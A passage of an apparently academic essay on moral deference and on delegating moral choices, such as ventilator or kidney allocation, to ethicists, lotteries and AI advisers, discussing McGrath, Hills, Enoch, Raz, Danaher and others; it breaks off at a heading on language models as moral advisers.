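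McGrath calls deference *pure* when someone defers because he thinks the other person has better moral judgement, rather than more knowledge of the situation. A student who accepts a history professor's claim that a particular Nazi was the worst is relying mainly on her knowledge of what each one did. His deference is impure, and few people would find it strange. McGrath also sees nothing odd in deferring when one is exhausted or has a stake in a quarrel. Much deference in hospitals is therefore unproblematic. If a psychiatrist thinks a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment because she has recognised signs of depression, the doctor can take her word for it. The puzzle arises only if the doctor knows everything the psychiatrist knows about the patient and still adopts her moral view because it is hers.

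McGrath doubts that the absence of moral truth explains why taking moral conclusions from an expert seems odd. If moral questions had no correct answers, she says, adopting someone else's moral opinion would be like deciding to enjoy a dish because a friend likes it. But people's reaction must depend on how they think of morality, whether or not they are right, and most people treat moral questions as having correct answers. They campaign over abortion, for example, in a way they never would over a matter of taste.

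McGrath also considers whether the explanation is that moral knowledge involves caring. Gilbert Ryle used this idea to explain why it sounds strange to say someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong, since people do not call ceasing to care "forgetting". Perhaps a listener can acquire a belief from testimony, but not a concern. McGrath was once attracted to this explanation but now thinks it gets the order wrong, because someone who realises he owes a colleague more respect usually begins to feel and act differently afterwards. If he can acquire that belief from testimony, the concern could follow.

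Driver (2006), in *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise*, examines the suggestion that people have to make moral judgements autonomously. She points out that someone who calls a painting beautiful only because a critic did also seems to be missing something, so a special demand for autonomy in ethics can't fully explain the worry about borrowed moral judgements. Rodríguez-López and Rueda add that a person still exercises autonomy in choosing an adviser and deciding whether to follow the advice, as patients do with their doctors. They also quote Driver's division of moral experts into good judges, good practitioners and good analysts, which roughly matches the kinds of expertise described earlier. McGrath's puzzle is mainly about judges, because practitioners and analysts can help without asking anyone to accept their verdicts.

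According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge. In McGrath's nonmoral example, it would be odd to take another person's word about the weather when both of you are looking out of the same window. This may well explain the reaction to the vegetarian, whose wife has no obvious advantage over him, but it gives the doctor no reason to distrust an ethicist he knows to be more reliable.

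### Hills on understanding the reasons

Alison Hills thinks that something is missing even when the expert is reliable. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting what others tell them. But she argues that morality also asks for *moral understanding*, which a verdict does not usually pass on. Let *p* be the claim that the doctor should accept a refusal, and let *q* be the reason, that the patient understands his illness and is acting on settled convictions. On her account, the doctor understands why *p* if he believes that *q* is the reason for *p* and can, in the right circumstances, do six things:

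- follow someone else's explanation of why *p* is true
- explain it in his own words
- conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, when told *q*
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason
- give the right reason, *q*, when told *p*
- give the right reason in a similar case when told the conclusion

Both *p* and *q* must be true, because nobody can understand why something is so if it isn't.

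Similar cases show most clearly what testimony leaves out. Suppose the ethicist tells the doctor to accept the refusal because the patient is acting on his religious beliefs. Next week another patient refuses the same drug, citing beliefs that a relative pressed on him the day before. A doctor who had only memorised the first verdict and the reason for it might accept this refusal too, while one who understood the verdict would see that the second patient's convictions may not be settled. Hills compares understanding to practical skills such as swimming, which people learn by practice and seldom by being told what to do.

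Understanding matters to Hills partly because it helps people judge new cases and partly because it affects how much credit an action deserves. An action has *moral worth* if it is right and the person does it for the right reasons. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and thought that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills considers someone who gives correct change only because another person said it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right, so she thinks his action also lacks moral worth. A doctor who accepts a patient's refusal only on the ethicist's word is in the same position, because he does what respect for the patient requires without responding to the reasons for it.

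Hills accepts that some people should find a reliable person and do as they are told, although others should practise making their own moral judgements. She compares the first group to someone who can't stop after one glass of wine, and who therefore should not try to copy a temperate person who can. Hills also borrows an example from Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant cases. When women told him that certain men were sexist, he should have believed them even if he couldn't see why. Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, go further and connect marginalised people's experience with a prima facie duty to defer.

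### Is less than ideal the same as bad?

A short blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding. It replies to Hills that deferring may therefore be less than ideal, but that people would not necessarily do better by ignoring reliable testimony. This seems right. A doctor who doesn't understand a case is no better off if he also makes the wrong decision, and he can follow the ethicist's advice now and try to work out the reasons later. In 2009 Hills claimed that ordinary adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony. Her 2013 conclusion, that trusting it is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, is much closer to her critics' view.

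Julia Markovits, whom Hills discusses, argues that acting on testimony can have moral worth. If a doctor has good evidence that a drug will help and tells her patient to take it, the patient also has good reason to take it. If he does so with the right motive, he seems to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish the doctor, who responds to evidence about the drug, from the patient, who responds to the doctor. But the doctor could deserve credit for seeing what would help, and the patient for trusting her sensibly.

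Robert Howell's version of the worry concerns character. He thinks virtue requires feelings, motives and beliefs that fit together, and that a belief taken on trust may remain isolated from the rest. Someone could accept that he should give a lot of money to the needy without feeling inclined to do it. Hills answers that a person can be just as unmoved by a conclusion he reached himself. Believing a reliable adviser might even be the first step towards a more integrated character.

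In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She considers Hills's definition too narrow because it emphasises explanations and inferences and leaves out, among other things, the importance of first-hand experience. A skilled nurse who can't explain her judgements, for example, seems to understand something important, but she would fail at least one of Hills's tests.

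Sliwa also doubts that there is a puzzle to solve. As Hills reports, some of the standard examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as whether it is right to help the needy. Their ignorance is troubling, but there is nothing wrong with asking someone. Ordinary requests for advice seem much less strange, as in Sliwa's example of a couple who ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier set of parents to contribute more to their expenses. *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* defends, against this kind of explanation, the view that moral deference is problematic. A defender of that view could also point out that the couple probably want to hear the friend's reasons, and might be dissatisfied with a bare "yes".

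That reply suggests that the dispute is mainly about bare verdicts. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people simply defer to from more cooperative testimony, which it argues can be a source of moral understanding. An ethics consultation can work like this if the ethicist answers the doctor's questions until he could handle a similar case without her. Hills could accept much of this, because she doesn't object to advice that people assess for themselves. Dishaw (2024) observes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent work still shares Hills's assumption that moral understanding means understanding *why* something is so.

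### Enoch on the risk of wronging someone

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, focuses on the risk of acting wrongly. In a version of the paper called *Moral Deference*, he argues that people have a duty to minimise this risk, at least other things being equal. Deferring to a more reliable expert can be the way to do that, in which case it is sometimes permissible, sometimes admirable and sometimes required.

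Suppose the doctor would wrong 30 of every 100 patients who refuse treatment if he relied on his own judgement, but only 10 if he followed the ethicist. By deciding alone, he would wrong 20 more patients so that he could act on his own understanding. He would find it hard to justify this to any of them, because he would be putting his own moral achievement ahead of the people he might wrong.

A doctor who values understanding can still weigh the value of acting on his own understanding, *u*, against the badness of wronging a patient, *w*. Deciding alone is better only if *u* is greater than (0.3 − 0.1)*w*, or a fifth of *w*. That may be true when the worst he can do is make a tactless remark, but it is very hard to believe when a patient could die.

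The condition that all other things are equal also matters, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the doctor's mistakes are pestering patients who have already made up their minds, while the ethicist's are letting depressed patients die. If the first kind of mistake has a badness of 1 and the second a badness of 10, the doctor's expected harm per patient is 0.3 and the ethicist's is 1. The doctor should then not follow the ethicist, even though she makes fewer mistakes.

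Deferring can also prevent the doctor from learning. If he follows the ethicist in 200 cases, he wrongs 20 patients. Suppose instead that he decides alone, and that practice reduces his error rate from 30% to 5% after the first 20 cases. He then wrongs 6 patients while learning and 9 afterwards, 15 in total. The understanding that Hills values would then protect patients as well as improve the doctor. But he would wrong 6 of the first 20 patients instead of 2. It would be better for him to follow the ethicist's verdicts at first and ask her to explain them, if he can learn as much that way.

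Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and explains it by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. Guilt and indignation respond to particular features of what someone did, such as the fear felt by a patient whom nurses held down. They do not respond in the same way to the bare thought that an act was wrong. Philosophers call attitudes to the particular features *de re* and attitudes to wrongness as such *de dicto*. A verdict without reasons supports only *de dicto* attitudes. Enoch thinks the same unease arises with any opaque evidence about morality, which indicates that an act is wrong without revealing why.

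Enoch and Hills therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The doctor may have a duty to follow the ethicist this afternoon and still lack something a better doctor would have. Where they conflict, Enoch's argument seems stronger the more the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

### When neither option is the wrong one

Enoch's argument depends on a difference between the risk of deciding alone and the risk of deferring. The table shows how that difference changes if some or all of the uncertainty is about whether there is a right answer. The second row is based on the assumption that neither option is wrong if there is no right answer.

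| Situation | Risk of a wrong choice if the doctor decides | Risk if he defers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal with a right answer | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| A refusal with a 50% chance of having a right answer | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Two patients with equal claims, either of whom he may treat | 0% | 0% | None |
| A strict dilemma between two patients | 100% | 100% | None |

If the two patients have equal claims, or the doctor faces a strict dilemma, his risk of doing wrong is the same whichever patient he chooses, so the ethicist can't lower it. In a borderline case, there is no determinate difference in wrongness for her to detect. The doctor still has a duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing in all of these cases, but it gives him no reason to adopt her choice.

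Even when neither patient is the wrong one to save, the person choosing could wrong one of them by the way he chooses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he would favour the patient who reminds him of his father, and a 10% chance that the ethicist would be influenced by something equally irrelevant. Either bias would be unfair to the other patient. Enoch's argument then supports following the ethicist, unless the hospital can hold a lottery instead.

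If it isn't true that the first patient ought to get the ventilator, nobody can understand why he ought to. A doctor who lets the ethicist pick therefore misses no reason for choosing that patient, which greatly weakens Hills's worry about acting without grasping the right reasons. But if the ethicist says that the first patient has the stronger claim and the doctor believes her, the doctor is worse off than if he had simply not known. He may look for whatever convinced her, notice that the first patient was younger, wrongly conclude that age was the reason, and start to favour younger patients.

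There is also a truth for him to understand, which is that neither patient has a stronger claim and a lottery is a fair way to choose. Suppose he knows this only because the ethicist told him, and two similar patients arrive next week, one with a slightly better chance of survival and everything else equal. He may hold another lottery even though the tie is broken, because he lacks the ability to draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Hills's worry is therefore weaker for the choice between the patients, but it still applies fully to the judgement that their claims are equal.

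### Advisers that inspire instead of instructing

The same dispute affects the design of machines that give moral advice. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss *artificial moral advisers*, AI systems that would help people become morally better. They distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred. If he points at the window and she looks for herself, he has inspired her to find out. An *authority machine* gives verdicts for users to accept at face value, whereas an *inspiration machine* helps them make up their own minds.

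Landes and colleagues prefer inspiration machines, partly for the reasons that Hills and Howell give. They add Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. Someone who always defers takes advantage of other people's moral thinking, and a community of such people would be less likely to notice when an authority was wrong. Landes and colleagues also warn about *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice, which they compare to the effect of satellite navigation on people's sense of direction. Users who lost access to an authority machine would be no better at moral judgement than before, and possibly worse.

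By this standard, a machine that makes every moral decision for its users is the purest authority machine. One that applies values its users entered is not much better, because they may accept its advice without questioning those values. Landes and colleagues favour the *Socratic assistant* proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which would supply relevant facts, ask users what they mean by a word, and point out contradictions and possible biases. They also like iSAGE, a proposed language model adapted to a person's past views and decisions, which would help her see what she values and whether her choices fit those values.

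According to Landes and colleagues, whether a machine is inspiring depends on whether users treat its output as worth considering but not as settled. Asking questions is not enough, because a question such as "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can imply a verdict. A plain assertion can also start someone thinking. They admit that getting users to do this is difficult, since people expect digital assistants to save them effort.

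Enoch's argument raises a harder problem. Suppose an authority machine would reduce the doctor's rate of wrongs from 30% to 10%, but a Socratic assistant would reduce it only to 25%. With the assistant, she would wrong 15 more patients in every hundred than with the machine. Landes and colleagues explicitly ask whether people become better moral agents, not whether they do the right thing. Their conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants to improve, but a hospital also has to protect the doctor's patients in the meantime.

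This objection has no force in dilemmas without a right answer, because no verdict could reduce the number of wrong choices. Inspiration is still possible, because it doesn't require the speaker to know anything. Landes and colleagues imagine that Rahij always jokes that Sonja has made a mess of her statistics. One day the joke prompts her to think again, and she finds a real mistake. A machine's questions could likewise prompt the doctor to consider whether anything relevant distinguishes the two ventilator patients, or whether he would accept the same reason if their positions were reversed. This could help him recognise that their claims are equal, whereas a machine built to always name a winner would do so even when neither patient had a stronger claim.

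Questions can mislead too. Lara and Deckers imagine their assistant repeatedly asking "Why?" and asking whether a reason is really the best one. A doctor who has drawn lots between two patients with equal claims has no reason for preferring the winner, and repeated questioning might push him to make one up. The assistant would have to accept "their claims were equal, so we drew lots" as a complete answer. If a woman with cancer is choosing between two treatments that are on a par, iSAGE could remind her what has mattered to her in the past, but it should not treat her earlier choices as decisive, because she may now want to commit to something new.

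## Reasons for delegating a moral choice other than expertise

When a doctor draws lots between two patients with equal claims to a ventilator, she relies on a method that has no expertise, so if she is right to do so, it must be for some other reason. Even if the expertise argument is sound, a hospital might still have reason to hand the choice to a triage officer, a machine or a coin. The delegate might be more impartial than the doctor, or the procedure fairer. Somebody may have to decide so that treatment can begin. A delegate might also act on the values of the people it serves, or relieve the doctor of a terrible burden.

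### Keeping favouritism out

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. A doctor with one ventilator could easily favour the patient she has known longer, or the one whose family is at the bedside.

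An impartial delegate would remove that influence. This is an advantage even if there is no right patient to choose, as long as some things should not affect the choice. A doctor can be sure that a patient's charm should not affect it without having any idea which patient to treat.

Impartiality is also easier to check than moral accuracy. If a triage officer settled 1,000 ties between a patient from a rich district and a patient from a poor one, and chose the patient from the rich district 560 times, the hospital would have strong evidence of bias, though it could not call any single choice wrong. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than one in 5,000 such series. The credentials problem, which makes people with true moral beliefs so hard to identify, is therefore much less serious when the aim is impartiality.

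Designers can keep a patient's race, wealth and looks out of a program. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that bias may return through other information, such as a postcode, which is a clue to both race and wealth. They suggest comparing how often otherwise similar Black and white patients would receive a kidney and correcting the program for any difference, though they admit that some bias would probably remain. Somebody has to record patients' race to make that comparison, even though the program must not use it when choosing who gets a kidney.

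But impartiality only removes bad reasons. An impartial doctor with two equal patients still has to pick one.

### Why lots are fair

The philosopher John Taurek defended tossing a coin in a more controversial case. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth of it. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance of living. Most philosophers think that numbers matter and that he should save the five, but they can accept a coin toss when there is one patient on each side.

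John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) explains what a coin toss achieves. He defines a claim as a reason to give a person something because it is owed to her, and he thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one ventilator, the only way to do that is to leave it unused and let both die. A coin toss gives each patient an equal chance of getting the ventilator, which partly substitutes for satisfying her claim. Even if that chance is worth nothing to the patient who loses and dies, as one might object, her family could not complain that the hospital treated her claim as the weaker one. They might suspect that if the doctor had picked on a whim.

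Alphabetical order would be just as quick and would ignore patients' merits just as fully, but a patient named Young would lose nearly every tie and could know this in advance.

A lottery can save fewer lives than a direct choice when patients' claims may differ. The nurse in the earlier example had a 60% chance of surviving on the ventilator and the teacher had a 70% chance. Over 100 such pairs, a hospital that always chose the teacher would expect to save 70 people, and one that tossed a coin would expect to save 65. Broome thinks fairness must be weighed against other goods, so he could accept that it doesn't justify losing five lives. A weighted lottery, which gives each patient a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim, would reduce the loss. But the hospital would need to know how much stronger one claim is than another, and nobody can say that about claims that are incomparable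 or on a par.

### Raz on authority

In an example from Danaher, two farmers agree that they should divide a field fairly but disagree about what would be fair, so they go to an arbitrator and follow her ruling in place of their own views. The example draws on Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which authorities serve people by mediating between them and the reasons that already apply to them. An arbitrator who merely told the farmers to divide the field fairly would not settle their disagreement.

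In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. He calls this the *normal justification thesis*. For example, a patient who knows nothing about dosages is more likely to get well if he obeys the pharmacist.

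In the pharmacist's case, the thesis works much like premise (1), because the pharmacist's instructions are more likely to be right than the patient's guesses. The thesis can also give someone authority over a doctor's choice between two equal patients. No order could help the doctor choose a better patient, because she has no more reason to treat one than the other. But the thesis concerns all the reasons that apply to her, and she also has reason to start treatment quickly and to avoid a quarrel with a colleague, which an order could help her do.

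Suppose each patient has a separate doctor, and nobody can connect the ventilator until both doctors name the same patient. That patient has a 70% chance of surviving if the doctors agree at once, but only 50% if they disagree first, because of the delay. Two doctors who choose independently at random will agree half the time, so the overall chance is 60%. If both obey a triage officer, it rises to 70%. The officer therefore passes Raz's test without knowing anything the doctors don't. As with driving on the left or the right, either choice works if everyone follows it. Once the officer has named a patient, the doctors have a new reason to treat that patient.

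The thesis assumes that people can comply better or worse with some of their reasons, but not that the question had a right answer before the authority settled it.

Some ways of settling a dispute are unacceptable. Selling the ventilator to the higher bidder would also end the quarrel, but it would ignore both patients' claims. Coordination is a weaker justification for delegating when each side thinks the other is badly wrong. People who disagree about assisted death, for example, do not mainly want a common answer. A hospital may still need a single policy, but those who disagree with it can reasonably ask who gave the policymakers their power and how to challenge them.

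Raz later added that authority is legitimate only where complying with reason matters more than deciding for oneself. This condition may not be met for the woman choosing between two cancer treatments that are on a par, especially if Chang is right that committing to one could give her a reason to choose it. The condition is easier to meet in the ventilator case, where neither patient benefits much from the doctor deciding without help.

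### Choosing as someone else would

An unconscious patient's daughter may know that her mother would rather be alert than free of pain. Even if neither of two treatments is better, the daughter can act on her mother's values by choosing the one that keeps her mother alert. The question of what her mother would choose usually has an answer, even if the question of which treatment is better does not. The daughter may well be an expert on that, and if she is, premise (1) supports relying on her. The expertise argument does not apply here, because there is something for her to be right about.

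Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to build this sort of knowledge into a program, using kidney transplants as their test case. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. The researchers first ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not influence who gets one. They then merge duplicate answers, clarify vague ones and add features that ethicists have proposed. New participants check the edited list. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority thought that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should. People disagreed more about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

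People are better at saying which features matter than how much they matter. The researchers therefore describe pairs of patients, one of whom may be younger while the other has waited longer, and ask who should get the kidney. With three features, there are three ways to divide them so that each patient has at least one advantage. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten features, and varying the size of each advantage adds more. Nobody could answer so many questions, so the researchers ask the most informative ones and use machine learning to find the model that best predicts each participant's choices. The model need not give each feature a fixed weight. Having several children might count in a patient's favour, but not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

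Participants may also choose to flip a coin, an option that the ethicist training GenEth did not have. A flip is hard to interpret because the participant might think the patients are equal, be unable to compare them, or not care about the difference. The researchers could use the small-improvement test to rule out an exact tie.

The program is meant to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To correct for ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their judgements change. To detect confusion, they would describe patients with three, six or nine features. Someone who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine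 may have lost track, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that the feature might matter more in that context. To reduce bias, researchers would leave out the features that participants themselves consider irrelevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all these methods when they wrote.

The program would advise the surgeon at 3 a.m., who would make a provisional choice and compare it with the prediction of a model trained on his judgements in hundreds of cases. Agreement would give him more confidence, and disagreement would be a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not claim that the model would reveal what is truly right, and they do not want to let it make the decision in the foreseeable future.

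This could help the surgeon to be true to himself, but the patients did not choose his values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that researchers can also combine individual models into a model of a group, and that people who pay for public hospitals have some right to see their values represented. They recognise that it is unclear which of the several ways to combine models is best. If half the public thinks dependants should count heavily and half thinks they should not count at all, a combined model may count them a little, a policy nobody supports.

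### Compromise or evidence?

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways to design a machine for people who disagree about morality.

| Solution | How the machine treats the disagreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | It applies a theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what | Consequentialism; principles that people would accept if they did not know their own place in society |
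| Compromise | It uses people's views as inputs to a fair settlement | Voting; combined weights for kidney patients |
| Epistemic | It uses people's views as evidence of the moral truth | Assigning a probability to each theory; MedEthEx |

It is usually obvious how to resolve disagreements that aren't moral. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, they can treat each other's beliefs as evidence. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, they need to compromise. But in a moral disagreement, Emma might think that she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, while Fred denies it and both want to do what is right. Robinson thinks it isn't obvious which solution their dispute calls for.

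One epistemic solution is to choose the option with the smallest expected moral loss. Suppose the machine gives Emma a 50% chance of being right. Keeping the money would be a wrong of size 10 if she is right, and giving it away would be a loss of size 1 if she isn't. Keeping it then has an expected loss of 5 and giving it away has an expected loss of 0.5, so the couple should donate. This method gives no guidance on choosing between two patients whose claims everyone knows to be equal, since the expected loss is the same either way.

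Robinson assumes that there are moral facts, but notes that if there are none about what morality requires, compromise may be the only solution that makes sense. The expertise argument supports a similar conclusion about single dilemmas. If a dilemma has no right answer, people's opinions cannot be evidence of one, but they can still count as votes. Robinson adds that moral facts would not automatically favour epistemic solutions, because morality might itself require a fair compromise. She considers moral solutions the weakest. A designer who picks a moral theory may pick the wrong one, and a designer who relies on shared principles has none to apply where people disagree.

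People can also disagree about which kind of solution to use, and about how to settle that disagreement. The designer has to start somewhere, and Robinson recommends starting where there is least moral risk, meaning the chance of making a moral mistake and what would be lost. A lottery between equal patients has low moral risk because most moral theories permit it. A program that gives weight to criminal records is much riskier. The advice is sensible, but people who disagree about morality will often disagree about how bad each mistake would be, and Robinson leaves open how to weigh the risks.

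MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025) summarises work in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three leading ways of fitting AI to human values: crowdsourcing, training on people's feedback and training on a written set of principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to believe a machine's moral outputs or gives those outputs enough political legitimacy.

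### Danaher on the burden of choosing

Danaher thinks that sparing people the burden of tragic choices can be a reason to let machines choose. He calls a choice tragic when it involves obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so that a moral remainder is left whatever the person does. A doctor may follow a fair rule, for example, and still be troubled by the death of a patient. Danaher considers tragic choices common because neither values nor people can simply be traded against each other. Someone who gives to a deworming charity abroad cannot give the same money to homeless people nearby, and may keep thinking about them.

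People who deny that real moral dilemmas exist will deny that the doctor's choice is tragic in Danaher's sense. He answers that it may be enough for the choice to seem tragic, because being unsure whether it is tragic is also distressing. This makes his argument easier to accept, but it changes the benefit of delegating the choice to a machine. If the doctor has done no wrong, the machine spares her distress rather than guilt she deserves.

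According to Danaher, people respond to tragic choices in three ways. In *illusionism*, they persuade themselves that nothing tragic happened. This spares them distress and lets them get on with their work, but it requires ignoring the truth and may not last. In *delegation*, they let someone or something else choose. In *responsibilisation*, they accept the choice as their own. This can build character, but others may blame them harshly for a conflict nobody could have resolved.

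Delegating a moral choice to another person passes the burden of making it to that person. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A triage officer might similarly suffer on behalf of dozens of bedside doctors. Danaher assumes that present-day machines do not suffer from the choices they make, so delegating to them causes less suffering.

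Delegation brings no relief if people still hold a human responsible for the machine's choice. Danaher therefore has to defend *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine causes an outcome for which nobody is responsible. He thinks people should welcome some of these gaps, though most writers on the subject want to prevent or close them. Much of the benefit comes before the choice, when the doctor and everyone else accept that it is not hers to make. It is then unreasonable to blame her for it later. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose their moral skills.

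### Four criticisms of Danaher

Danaher distinguishes *reasoned delegation*, in which the delegate weighs the considerations in someone's place, from delegation to chance. This distinction bears on the first criticism, that a coin can relieve a doctor as easily as a machine can. He discusses work by Perry and Zarsky, who defend lotteries in law when the interests on each side seem equally weighty and time and resources are short. For example, three sailors on a raft that can carry only two might draw lots. Danaher agrees, and adds that machines can help to run large lotteries, but he thinks many tragic choices need reasoned delegation. When a health service divides its budget among hospitals and treatments, the options are not obviously equal, and there is more information about them than anyone can absorb. This is a good reply for budgets, but it concedes the criticism when the choice is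 between two equal patients, because a coin, like a machine, doesn't suffer from making the choice.

The second criticism is that somebody still decides to delegate. Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not, and that awareness of the tragedy should make people slower to blame. He also doubts that the managers should have borne responsibility for a tragic outcome in the first place. This last reply matters most, because Di Nucci assumes in his comparison that they should. However, it would not excuse managers who ignored signs that the machine was faulty, since Danaher requires the machine to be reliable.

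Critics may also worry about *agency laundering*, in which people hide their responsibility behind a machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham accuse Facebook of this. After its software helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements, the company denied responsibility by pointing to the complexity of a system that it controlled and profited from. Danaher answers that nothing is wrongly hidden if nobody should be responsible for a tragic choice. To stop companies from abusing this excuse, he wants people to discuss openly, before anyone delegates a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether the relief is worth the loss of human agency. Insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm.

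The fourth criticism is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Some American states used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Researchers then showed that a program cannot, in general, meet several plausible standards of fairness at once.

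Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another will. A program identifies 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. It wrongly flags 20% of the first group's 50 non-reoffenders, but only 5% of the second group's 80. When standards conflict like this, a programmer has to decide which one to give up, whereas a judge can leave the matter vague.

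Danaher accepts that machines can have this effect, but says designers could make them opaque, so that nobody sees how they balance the values. This is the least attractive part of his position. The family of a patient who did not get the ventilator would have good reason to ask how the machine chose, and the doctor's peace of mind is a poor reason not to tell them. Opacity is also hard to reconcile with his hope that openness will prevent agency laundering.

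### Later responses

A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, had earlier argued for closing accountability gaps around autonomous weapons, but welcomed Danaher's challenge to the assumption that such gaps should be closed. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, agree with Danaher that some gaps are welcome, but find his reason too narrow. They think that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer even if he feels nothing and nobody finds out.

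Munch and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, has died in a fight with a woman called Dora, who also died. One attacked wrongfully and the other defended herself. They say the parent should hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody else would ever learn who was. If that is right, a machine that makes as many mistakes as a human official has one advantage, because no person becomes a wrongdoer through its mistakes. They add that other considerations can outweigh this advantage.

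Munch and colleagues also imagine two racist recruiters, one who enjoys rejecting Black applicants and one who no longer cares. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any burden, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them. Munch and colleagues think the recruiters' lives would go better if a machine took over. They may be right, but the example doesn't test this well, because the obvious reason to replace the recruiters is to protect the applicants.

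Delegating to a machine would also deprive people of the good of deciding correctly. Munch and colleagues reply that the bad of deciding wrongly can matter more. If each correct decision counts as +10 and each wrong one as −10, an official who makes two correct decisions has the same total as one who makes three correct decisions and one racist rejection, but most people would rather be the first official.

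This argument adds little in the ventilator case if the doctor is permitted to treat either patient, since she would do no wrong even if she made the choice herself. It matters more if she might choose out of prejudice, or if she faces a strict dilemma, in which she will do wrong whichever patient she treats.

### When a machine is better than a coin

The table shows which delegate each reason favours, and what the people affected can demand in return.

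| Reason to delegate | Equal claims | Claims that may differ | What people can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | A coin | A machine, if tests find little bias | Regular checks, with published results |
| Fair procedure | A coin | A weighted lottery, if the weights are known | A rule announced in advance and a draw that others can verify |
| Settling a dispute | Either, if everyone will follow it | A machine or person that respects the limits on acceptable answers | Legitimate appointment and a way to appeal |
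| Fidelity | A coin, if the person would want one | A machine or person who knows the person's values | Consent, or a public say when the values are a community's |
| Relief | Either | A machine | Public debate before anyone delegates |

A reasoning machine is most useful for finding out whether the claims are equal. A hospital could use it to look for relevant differences between patients, then hold a lottery if the machine finds none. The designers would have to make sure it didn't keep searching until it found some trivial difference. If survival estimates are often wrong by several percentage points, the hospital has little reason to deny a patient a ventilator because the program gave her a 70.0% chance of survival and someone else 70.1%. But if the estimates are accurate on average, tossing a coin between patients who are 4 points apart will lose two more lives per 100 pairs than always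 choosing the patient with the better chance. Deciding how many points to ignore is also a moral choice, and the hospital should make it openly.

The Andersons would not let machines decide where ethicists disagree. Their restriction makes sense for a program that weighs dependants against criminal records, but it need not stop a program from running a lottery that a public rule already requires.

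The choice between the two cancer treatments concerns the woman's own life, so a hospital should not use a coin or a predictive model to make it unless she agrees, however accurate the model's predictions about her are. Two patients who need the same ventilator can seldom give such consent, because each wants the ventilator and both may be unconscious. Usually the most a hospital can do is adopt a rule that people could examine and contest before they fell ill. Accountability matters especially when a doctor delegates to be relieved of the choice, because the doctor gets the benefit and the patients bear the risk of a bad decision by the machine.

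## What studies of language models as moral advisers measure

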